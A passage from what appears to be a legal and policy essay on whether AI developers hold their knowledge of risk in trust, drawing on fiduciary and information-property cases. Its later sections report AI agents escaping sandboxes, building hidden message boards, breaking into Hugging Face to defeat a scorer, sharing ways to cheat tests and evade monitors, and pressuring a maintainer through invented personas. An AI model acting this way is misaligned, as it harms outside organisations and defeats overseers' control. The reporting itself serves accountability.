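A last group of sceptics think that existing law could supply every duty worth having. According to *Information Fiduciaries and the Duty to Care for Data* (2021), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court relied on negligence law to hold that organisations collecting personal data must take reasonable care to protect people from harm. As FTC chair, Khan used consumer protection law. Swift (2025), in *Khan, former FTC officials say they left 'durable blueprint'*, reports that Khan and other former officials described a "paradigm shift" away from policing only deceptive conduct in privacy cases. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the safeguards that failed to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

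Company law may also help. Serwin and colleagues argue that Delaware's existing duties already require directors to oversee how their companies obtain and use data, because modern businesses can't run without data. They cite Meta's estimate that a privacy change by Apple would cost Meta about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. By the same reasoning, a board that ignored evidence that its model was dangerous would be neglecting a threat to the company. But directors owe this duty to the corporation, so it protects patients only when harming them would also harm the business.

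| Kind of law | What triggers it | What it would do about the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that causes harm | Let an injured patient sue after an accident |
| Nuisance, in Balkin's sense | Making outsiders bear a business's costs | Probably nothing until somebody bears a cost |
| Consumer protection | Deceptive or unfair practices | Punish a false claim that the monitoring always works |
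| Reporting statute | Events that legislators have listed | Require a report, if the list covers test failures |
| Fiduciary duty | Disloyalty, carelessness or withholding material facts | Require an honest assessment and a timely warning |

A fiduciary duty would add three things to ordinary law. First, nobody would have to prove harm. If the company concealed the three runs and no harm followed, negligence would offer no remedy, but a fiduciary would still have breached its duty. The Pennsylvania ruling also left open what counts as harm when somebody misuses personal data, and the article that discusses it proposes using fiduciary law to answer that question. Still, a legislature can punish harmless breaches without imposing a duty of loyalty, as it does with speeding on an empty road.

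Fiduciary law also bars self-dealing. Liability for negligence depends mainly on whether a decision was reasonable, so managers who dismissed the three runs to protect a launch date would escape liability if a careful person could have reached the same conclusion. The ban on the uncle buying the boy's shares has no such exception. But a company can't avoid having an interest in its own products, and a complete ban on profiting from them would close it down. A workable rule would have to be narrower. For example, it might bar anyone whose bonus depends on the launch from deciding what the test results mean, and a statute could impose that rule too.

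The fiduciary duty that would be hardest to replace with a statute is candour without being asked. A reporting statute covers only what its drafters thought of, and few of them would have listed Google's misapplied training penalty. A fiduciary would have to consider whether the people at risk would want to know about a problem, even if no statute required its disclosure.

Legislators could deal with this by adding a clause requiring developers to report any other finding a reasonable person would think important. Richards and Hartzog suggest that loyalty can also guide officials interpreting unclear rules, so a regulator unsure whether three test failures were reportable could resolve the doubt in favour of the people exposed to the model. The developer would then owe much of a fiduciary's candour without a court having to decide whether it was a trustee.

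## Can knowledge be held in trust?

People who say that AI developers hold their knowledge of risk in trust seem to assume that it belongs to the public, because a trustee looks after something for somebody else. A reporting statute can order a company to publish a test result without deciding whom the result belongs to. The phrase "in trust" may only be a figure of speech here, but a trust has an exact legal meaning, and courts have had to decide whether information can be held in one.

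### What a trust needs

Outside charity law, a trust needs property that a court can identify, an intention to create a trust over it, and identifiable beneficiaries. The boy's trust has all three, because his mother left £200,000, wrote a will making her brother the trustee, and named her son. If she had left her brother the money "in the hope that he will be good to his friends", he could probably have spent it on himself. She would have expressed a hope rather than given an instruction, and nobody could draw up a definite list of his friends.

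Fox (2022), in *Snell's Equity*, explains that a beneficiary can make the trustee account for the fund and run it on the agreed terms, and that some of the beneficiary's rights also bind outsiders. If the uncle gave the boy's shares to a girlfriend, the boy could claim them back from her, although she had never promised him anything. This is why lawyers treat a beneficiary's interest as a kind of property. In *Digital Assets* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes property rights as enforceable, in principle, against anyone. A personal right binds only someone who has taken on a duty.

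If the public owned a developer's findings in this sense, it could demand them from anyone who had them, including a rival that bought the company's files. One problem with the literal claim is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic declared a trust over test results in any of the commitments described earlier. A company could fix that by signing a declaration of trust, but it is less clear that a finding can be put into a trust.

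### Why information fits badly

If the uncle gives away the boy's watch, the boy no longer has it, but a developer that tells a hospital about the three runs still knows about them and loses only its secret. Lawyers call the watch "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use of it interferes with other people's. *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that information in itself would stay outside property law even under the Commission's proposals. Several people can also produce the same information independently, and the firm gives weather data as an example. Two laboratories could find the same fault in a model that anyone can download, without taking anything from each other.

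English judges have long been reluctant to treat information as property. In a 2014 case, a data management company lost after refusing to release a publisher's database until the publisher paid its bill, as a garage may keep a car until the owner pays for repairs. Techdirt's *UK Court Says Information Stored Electronically Is Not 'Property'* (2014) quotes Lord Justice Floyd as saying that the disk and the legal rights over its contents are property, but "the information itself has never been."

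A person can hold rights over information in trust. Lau, Penner and Wong (2019) point out in *The Basics of Private and Public Data Trusts* that almost any right with economic value qualifies, including a patent, a copyright or a contractual right to open somebody's files. They imagine a phone company and a transport operator that each give a trustee continuing access to their data. The trustee lets others use the data on agreed terms, and the two companies share the profits.

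A developer could do something similar for safety by signing a contract that gives an independent trustee the right to read all its test logs, for the benefit of the hospitals that use its models. The trustee would then see the three runs and would have to act on them for the hospitals. This would be a real trust, with the access right as its property. But it would exist only if the developer agreed to it, so it doesn't support the claim that developers already have such a duty.

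### The solicitor who bought the shares

The House of Lords came closest to treating information as trust property in a case about a textile company. Charles Phipps had left his family an estate that included 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, which was doing badly. In December 1956 the family trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, and Phipps's son Tom represented the trust at the company's annual meeting. They decided that somebody friendly had to take control. One of the trustees, an accountant, told them he would not consider the trust buying more shares "under any circumstances". So the two men bought shares with their own money.

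According to Hicks's *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, Boardman told the company's chairman during the negotiations that he was acting for the trust, and obtained detailed trading accounts and information about factories in Coventry and Nuneaton and property in Australia. He and Tom Phipps took over the company, sold the unprofitable parts, and made about £75,000. The trust made about £47,000 on its own shares. Tom's brother John, who was entitled to five-eighteenths of the estate, sued for his share of the two men's profit.

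In *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), the House of Lords ruled by three votes to two for John Phipps, a beneficiary of a family trust. Everyone accepted that the two men he sued had been honest, and the courts allowed them generous pay for their work, but they had profited from their position without the informed consent of all the beneficiaries.

The men lost, but no majority of the judges agreed that the information they had used was trust property. Lord Hodson and Lord Guest thought that confidential information could be trust property and that the men had speculated with it. Lord Cohen, the third judge in the majority, did not think it was property in the strict sense. He found the men liable because they had obtained both the information and the chance to buy while acting for the trust. Lord Upjohn, dissenting, said that information in general "is not property at all", and saw no realistic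 conflict of interest, since the trust was never going to buy.

Hicks went back to the printed case papers and found that the courts had recognised a trust over part of what the men gained. But the trust was over the shares, although John Phipps eventually settled for money. Shares are easy to hand over, and the judges did not need to decide how anyone would hand back knowledge.

Lord Cohen's reasoning is more useful for AI because it doesn't require anyone to own information. It binds a person who learns something while acting for somebody else. The trust, in effect, sent Boardman to the company's meeting, but the developer's engineers test its product on its behalf. An outside evaluator who gets access to a model to protect the public, then sells shares because of what she finds, is a better match for Boardman.

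### A patient's file

Doctors' records are a more promising comparison, since a doctor learns things that matter to someone else's safety. Dr. Elizabeth McInerney advised a new patient, Margaret MacDonald of New Brunswick, to stop taking thyroid pills that earlier doctors had prescribed. MacDonald stopped, began to worry about her previous care, and asked for her complete file. McInerney gave MacDonald copies of her own notes but withheld the other doctors' reports, saying that they belonged to those doctors.

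In *McInerney v. MacDonald* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada decided that a patient, MacDonald, could read and copy everything her doctor had considered in treating her, including other doctors' reports. Justice La Forest, writing for the court, accepted that the doctor owned the physical records. He disagreed with the trial judge, who had compared the file to a portrait, which belongs to the customer who paid for it and not to the artist. But he reasoned that what a patient reveals to a doctor remains, in a fundamental sense, her own, and that the doctor holds it "in a fashion somewhat akin to a trust" and must use it for her benefit.

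A doctor could still refuse to show a patient the file if doing so was likely to cause substantial harm to the patient or someone else. She would have to justify the refusal in court, because she knew what was in the file and the patient did not.

La Forest saw no need to "reify" the patient's interest by calling it property, since the doctor's fiduciary duty protected her well enough. He also argued that a patient needs access to her file because she may otherwise be unable to find out whether her doctor has been loyal, a reason that applies wherever the information came from. The hospital patient could say the same about a developer that has judged its own test results. But this argument works only if the developer already owes her loyalty, so it can support a right to check whether the developer is meeting that duty but can't create the duty.

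Some people feared that doctors would write less candid notes if patients could read them, much as Amerada feared that companies would be less frank with their auditors. La Forest answered that doctors must keep accurate records and risk liability if they don't. That answer is weaker for AI companies, because no settled professional standard fixes how many tests a developer should run, and one that had to open its files might run fewer.

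### Australia's refusal

Four years later, the High Court of Australia reached the opposite conclusion in *Breen v Williams* (1996). Julie Breen had received silicone breast implants in 1977, and a plastic surgeon, Cholmondeley Williams, treated her for complications the following year. In 1984 another doctor diagnosed a leak. She later wanted Williams's records to help her decide whether to join the settlement of an American lawsuit against the implants' manufacturer. Williams said she could have them if she released him from any claim over his treatment. When she sued, he offered a written report on their contents instead, but she claimed a right to the records themselves. The court ruled against her.

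Justices Dawson and Toohey rejected the claim that the patient owned the information separately from the paper. In their view nobody owns information, because once one person has told another, "it belongs equally to them both". They also thought that a doctor does not represent a patient as an agent or trustee does. He does his own professional work, and the law of contract and negligence requires him to do it with care. They wrote that La Forest had reached his result "by assertion rather than analysis". They thought that fiduciary law requires only loyalty, which bears on whether a developer's duty goes beyond disclosure.

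This is a fair criticism of La Forest's trust language. He said the information remained the patient's but declined to call it property, and did not explain very clearly what interest the patient then had in it. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the metaphor, and even the Australian judges accepted part of it. Chief Justice Brennan thought a doctor must give a patient information on reasonable request, for a reasonable fee, if refusing might harm her health. He based this duty on the fact that she had let the doctor gather the information for the sake of her health.

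So the two courts disagreed about a patient's right to read her file, but much less about what a doctor should tell her when her health is at stake. AustLII's *Access to medical records* explains that amendments to Australia's federal Privacy Act later overrode the rule in *Breen* and extended patients' access to their records.

### Who produced the knowledge

MacDonald's file held information about her own body that she had given her doctors or let them gather by examining her. The three runs came from the developer's tests of its own product on its own computers. The patient whose hospital plans to buy the model confided nothing to the developer, and the logs contain no information about her.

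If the findings belong to anyone, the company has a better claim than the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's ban on taking private property without compensation protected a pesticide maker's health, safety and environmental data, to the extent that state law treated the data as a trade secret. A developer could make the same argument about unpublished test results.

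But it could not always keep them secret. The US Department of Justice argued in the same case that disclosing safety data to consumers was a condition on the right to sell potentially dangerous chemicals. The Court accepted that the government takes nothing from a company that submits its data knowing the terms. Kapczynski (2022), a law professor at Yale, also describes older Supreme Court decisions that rejected trade secret claims when they conflicted with the public's right to know. A legislature can therefore make developers publish findings even though the public doesn't own them.

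Defenders of the trust idea can try to show that the public helped produce the knowledge. The most obvious argument is that developers trained their models on text that millions of people wrote. Those writers may well have a good claim to payment, or to a say in how companies use their work, but that doesn't give them a claim to the results of tests on the models. Similarly, a farmer who sells wheat to a bakery doesn't own the bakery's hygiene reports. If the bakery had stolen the wheat, he would have a very good claim to its price, but no better claim to the reports.

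A "civic data trust" is the nearest thing to a legal model for this argument. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed one in 2018 for a district of Toronto that it planned to fill with sensors. As Lau and colleagues describe it, an independent body would have controlled the data and made sure that the people and institutions it came from received the benefits. That model could suit training data and also people's conversations with an AI assistant, which are much closer to MacDonald's file than the three runs are. If a developer studied the diabetic woman's chats and found that its assistant had given her the wrong insulin doses, the finding would be about her and would rest on things she had confided. On La Forest's reasoning, she would have a strong claim to see it.

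Another argument is that the findings concern dangers to the public, but findings can matter to people without being about them. In the dam case, the inspection report matters enormously to the people downstream, but it is about the dam, and the owner paid for it. The danger gives those people a reason to demand a warning, and that reason would be just as strong if a rival engineer had found the crack.

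Government help is a better argument where it exists. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some frontier models before release, so taxpayers paid for part of what the companies learned. If a public institute's staff had designed the test that exposed the three runs, the developer could hardly say the finding was entirely its own.

But the institute would then hold the result too, and it would be the more natural trustee. The judges in *Breen* discussed an English case in which the Court of Appeal held that a public health authority must administer its property, including patients' records, in accordance with its public purposes. A government institute is in much the same position. The company could reply that it had opened its model to the institute only on condition of secrecy. Whether the public learned anything would depend on the terms of that agreement and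 whether the institute should have accepted them.

### Owning, seeing and using

These objections defeat the claim that the public owns the knowledge. Courts mostly deny that information is property, and even if they recognized it as property, the developer would have the strongest claim to its own findings.

Users still have a good moral claim to see what a developer has learned from their own conversations, and in Canada they could argue for a legal right by analogy with patients' right to see their medical records. Everyone else needs a statute, or a rule that makes disclosure a condition of sale, as with pesticides. A right to see information on request would also do little for a hospital patient who doesn't know there is anything to ask for.

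The most defensible reading of "held in trust" is that it limits how the holder may use what it knows. The law already limits the use of information that nobody owns. In *Coco v Clark*, an English High Court case, one side had supplied confidential information for a joint venture and complained that the other was using it for its own purposes. The judge called confidence "the cousin of trust". The Australian judge Sir William Deane, whom Brennan quoted in *Breen*, traced duties of confidence to "an obligation of conscience arising from the circumstances" in which a person is told or obtains information.

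After the three runs, the developer's lawyers might add a clause to the hospital's contract making it liable for any failure of the monitoring software, without telling it what the runs showed. Or the sales team might stop offering the model to banks, whose security staff would notice the problem, and concentrate on hospitals, whose staff wouldn't. Either way, the company would be using its private knowledge against the people it exposes to the risk. A limit on how it may use that knowledge would forbid this, no matter who owned the test logs. The limit would also forbid managers from interpreting the results to suit the launch date, because launching on the basis of a private finding is one way of using it.

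The confidence cases don't establish this limit by themselves, because they mostly protect the person who supplied the information, usually by keeping it secret. The hospital patient supplied nothing and wants the information disclosed. Her claim has to rest on the dependence argument, that the developer is exposing her to a danger only it can assess. Someone who thinks that only an undertaking creates loyalty would say that the developer owes her a warning and reasonable care, and that the new contract clause is a matter for the law of fraud.

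## How far the public depends on developers for knowledge of AI risk

The dependence argument would be weaker if the hospital patient, or someone acting for her, could learn about the danger another way. Outsiders found out a good deal about AI risk in 2025 and 2026 without any company's help. They also missed things that only the companies had on record, several of which the companies had missed too.

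### Six kinds of knowledge

Anyone can test how a released model behaves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which METR carried out in early 2025 without the company's involvement. DeepSeek lets people download its models, so a university team can also retrain them or remove their safeguards. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models. Academics can therefore study models roughly as capable as the leading ones were a few months ago, but they can't study the inner workings of a closed model that a hospital is about to buy.

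Free access doesn't guarantee that testers will find a rare fault. Suppose the developer released the model that switched off its monitoring in 3 runs out of 1,000. A hospital that ran 100 tests would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing this at least once. It would need about 1,000 tests for a 95% chance, and it would have to think to look for the fault. Released models also have filters that block dangerous requests, and ordinary customers can't turn them off.

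Outsiders have a much harder time learning what goes on inside a company. They can test an unreleased model only with permission. They also can't see a company's training mistakes, as Google's misapplied penalty showed, and they learn about its plans mostly from its announcements. Evaluators who learn more must often keep it confidential. METR (2026) gives information about unreleased models only to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

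| Kind of knowledge | What outsiders can find out for themselves | What they need the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of released models | Most of it, with enough tests | Behaviour with the filters off |
| Behaviour of unreleased models | Almost nothing, unless the model affects someone outside | Permission to test, and past results |
| Training methods and data | General lessons from open-weight models | What happened in the company's own training runs |
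| Incident logs | Victims' own records, and traces on public websites | Which model acted, why, and how often |
| Safeguards and their failures | Weaknesses in released products | Whether internal monitoring was running |
| Plans | What the company announces | Nearly everything else |

### What evaluators see, and on what terms

A few organisations have more access to developers' models than the public does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives advanced models under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to Country News, and can have the filters against cyberattacks switched off. In July 2026 it ran one hacking exercise 122 times on seven models working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

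AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people online and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

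AISI, a government body, found and published this behaviour, so knowledge of how frontier models misbehave isn't confined to their developers. But no customer could have repeated the exercise, because the companies don't sell the models in that configuration. AISI relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation, which they could withdraw. It also found the behaviour partly by luck, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

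METR works under terms it negotiates with each company. After it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed what METR had removed from the published version, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the removals did not affect the conclusions. A year later METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions.

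In November METR published two assessments based on much wider access. For one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have raised that doubt with much authority without such access.

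The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, as the people below the dam would have to trust an independent engineer.

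### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 is the best test of who knows what, because the victim, the developer and an outside evaluator all published accounts of it. OpenAI traces the first signs to May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed online files it couldn't reach to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to get onto the internet and failed, but left a file in a software store that many agents shared. On 12 May, another agent used the same store to ask for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

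By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they learned there. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

After the next warning, the alert of 27 June, staff let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared store. Staff investigating found that agents had gained administrator control of the store, so they took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered, although a team had seen one in use in May. By 8 July the agents had built another message board.

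Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on its computers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort serious signals from routine ones, caught the intrusion. The company described it publicly on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as a system of autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents ran on. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. An outsider with good records and a downloadable model could therefore reconstruct most of what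 the agents had done to it, but not why they had done it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own network, which agents were by then attacking too. Staff did not at first connect this with the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and OpenAI's server name had come up in its investigation.

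The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. For the next few weeks, outsiders had only part of OpenAI's account. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its first statement and promised more, according to Fortune (2026).

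Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI through the server name, but it could hardly have learned on its own that the attackers were agents taking a test, so the public depended on OpenAI to explain that. OpenAI itself needed Hugging Face to tell it that another company had been attacked, because its alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all concerned its own computers. The last alert might have led staff to the stolen credentials even if Hugging Face had said nothing, but they would still have had to work out what the credentials meant.

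OpenAI had the records, and some of its staff had seen warning signs, but the people who could have stopped the tests had not connected them. The company was therefore not simply choosing whether to mention a danger it knew about. A duty limited to publishing what managers already knew would have led it to disclose very little before 20 July.

### What METR learned inside OpenAI

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August and published their findings on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave the public its first detailed outside account of why the agents had attacked.

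About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. They had found another way to produce the right answer but believed an automatic scorer would check how they got it. They apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat.

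METR learned this from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and from conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. Hugging Face's 17,000 events could not have shown any of it.

The investigation also shows how much an evaluator's knowledge can depend on what a company chooses to share. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 more, with some overlap. The researchers checked the new set by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had the transcripts of agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An evaluator can therefore test whether a company has been forthcoming, but METR needed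 a separate copy of the message board to do so, which OpenAI had also supplied.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, which left out the agents' behaviour in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own network. The two sides also agreed to exclude several subjects:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training;
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
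- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

METR could not question the research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it withheld some background on the model's training. It also limited METR to thirty direct extracts from agents' reasoning. Apart from the redactions described in the report, METR did not think OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions.

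METR's three researchers could not have read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They caught several errors. They had no evidence that the model had misled them, but they could not rule it out. They depended on OpenAI for both the documents and the model that read them.

Critics thought the terms of METR's access were too narrow. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that this access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that METR wanted to stay on good terms with the company. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with companies and that its wish not to discourage future invitations had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.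 The criticism is fair, but the alternative in August was an account written by OpenAI alone.

### Victims who did not know

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs such tests.

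In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems during the hour it was available. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found all three within a day of starting to look. Anthropic got through to two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

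The claim that only the developer can see what happened is strongest for these incidents. The victims did not know that they were victims, and Irregular had not noticed the misconfiguration, so nobody could have asked Anthropic about the incidents, just as nobody could ask about the three runs. Anthropic had the transcripts, but it read them for this purpose only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to. The public therefore learned about Anthropic's models, as well as OpenAI's, because OpenAI was candid.

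The public learned in early August that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems during a test, after a similar mistake by Irregular had left internet access open. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) says that Meta disclosed this on 5 August, but Fortune (2026) reports that the news site The Information published the story first and Meta then confirmed it. Irregular told Reuters that it was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had already disclosed (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Neither Meta nor Irregular named the organisation in these accounts, so the public still depends on them to have told the right people.

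### Traces that anyone could read

A company has more difficulty keeping its agents' behavior secret when they act on public websites. In September 2026 independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported that AI agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, as a message board. Nolan reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, in which they shared ways of cheating on tests and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The edits stopped soon after visitors connected with OpenAI viewed the site, and the researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found out and stopped the agents.

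OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and according to one of them, it refused to answer. The researchers learned more from a public website than the two members learned from OpenAI.

A group of volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class, but could not link the activity on most of them to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of what they found has not been independently confirmed. Volunteers can read what agents wrote, but usually only the company running the agents can say whose they were, what task they had and whether anyone tried to stop them.

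### Which way the gap is moving

Evaluators' access has improved. In October 2026 METR was reviewing a document that Anthropic could have stopped it from discussing. By November it was publishing conclusions based on extensive private data and had the right to tell readers when redactions mattered. Anthropic has also discussed giving METR all the transcripts from its three incidents and some access to the models involved, and AISI wants METR to review its own transcripts. Open-weight models also reduce the public's dependence on developers, because people can study them without permission.

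The change is smaller for the public. Evaluators increasingly see evidence that they can't share, so readers get a second opinion but not the evidence they need to form their own. More of the danger also now arises before release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, and only a small number of its staff used it. Customers won't find out about a model like that by testing the products they can buy.

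Access also depends on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out, and the published facts don't settle who is right. Either way, the firings give OpenAI's remaining staff a reason to be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and METR had relied on conversations with staff to understand the July incident.

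A technical change could leave everyone, including developers, knowing less about why models misbehave. According to Nolan, OpenAI's tests of its newer model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. METR relied largely on such reasoning to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. If later models reveal less of their reasoning, an evaluator with every log might still not know why a model switched off its monitoring, and the developer might not know either.

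## Does the public trust AI developers or only rely on them?

People who can't see the evidence behind a safety report have to take the developer's or an evaluator's word for it. They may do so because they trust the source, or because they have nothing better to go on. The difference matters because only someone we trust can betray us, and people who call a trustee disloyal usually mean that he betrayed somebody. Scholars also often justify fiduciary law as a way of protecting trust. *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* describes Lawrence Mitchell's version of this argument. Business partners can't foresee everything their venture will bring, so the law punishes disloyalty to give each a reason to trust the other. If the public merely relies on AI developers, as commuters rely on a timetable, there may be no trust for the law to protect.

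### Kant's neighbours

Immanuel Kant is said to have taken his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours set their clocks by it. Annette Baier wrote in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down. They relied on his habits, but trusting him would have required relying on his goodwill towards them.

People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier's example is a shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go will still shop there, relying on new security guards to deter the poisoner. They may also rely on the shopkeeper's fear of losing money. Baier thought they might also trust him a little to want his customers unharmed, at least while that doesn't get in the way of his profits.

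Many people probably see AI companies much the same way. But this kind of trust ends when safety starts to cost money, which is when a duty of loyalty matters most. The uncle has to protect the boy's money even if he could make more for himself by neglecting it.

Baier's account of how trust goes beyond reliance closely resembles a description of a fiduciary. A person who trusts lets someone else look after something she cares about and leaves him some discretion over how to do it. The special danger is harm she hasn't noticed yet, because a bad surgeon, for example, can pass off carelessness as an honest judgement that turned out badly. So we trust surgeons to use their discretion competently and without malice, and not to mislead us about how they used it. These expectations roughly match a fiduciary's duties of care, loyalty and candour.

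Not every failure to meet them is a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote "betrayed, or at least let down", and that later philosophers have mostly ignored the second part. A developer that made an honest mistake in a safety report would let its readers down, but one that left out the three runs to protect its launch date would come much closer to betraying them.

### A hospital manager reads a safety report

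Suppose the developer launches on time. It states in its safety report that the monitoring software performed well in testing, and it leaves out the three runs. The hospital's IT manager reads the report and decides not to pay for a separate logging system. Months later the model switches off its monitoring, and nobody can work out which patients' treatment it rescheduled.

On Baier's account, whether the manager trusted the developer depends on why she believed the report. If she thought no company would risk a lawsuit by hiding a fault, then, like a customer in the shop, she was relying on the developer's fear of being sued. If she thought the developer's staff cared whether hospitals were harmed, she trusted them.

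The philosopher Richard Holton looked instead at the attitude of the person who relies. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* summarises his view that trust is reliance from a "participant stance", the attitude we take towards people and not towards things. Someone who trusts is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails her. The manager would only be annoyed if a thermometer gave a wrong reading. If she would feel wronged when the developer failed her, she trusts it, even if she knows that it wants her money.

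This explains what trust feels like, but the feeling can be mistaken, as when a man feels betrayed by his car. The manager's anger is evidence that she trusted the developer, but it doesn't show that she was entitled to.

*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* also raises a puzzle for both Baier and Holton, because people can rely on something for practical reasons but can't trust for such reasons. A tight budget may give the manager good reason to rely on the report without giving her any reason to trust the company.

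On Katherine Hawley's account, trusting people means relying on them to keep a commitment that you believe they have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work and lets you eat the leftovers. You may come to rely on them, but if she brings less one day, you have no grounds for complaint. If the two of you had agreed to share lunch, you might reasonably expect an apology.

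The hospital manager easily passes this test. By publishing the report, the company appeared to take responsibility for its accuracy, and she relied on the company having done so. She did not need to think anyone there wished her well. But on this account, she trusted the company to tell the truth about its tests, which is much less than trusting it to put patients first.

Hawley later doubted, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, whether we need to distinguish trust from reliance for organisations at all. She compared a group's report to a reading from a complicated machine. Nobody resents the machine for a wrong reading, but we can hold its designers, operators and maintainers responsible even without knowing who they are, just as you can resent whoever wrote graffiti on your front door. On this view, the manager should blame the people who left out the three runs, or those who set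 up a reporting process that let them do it.

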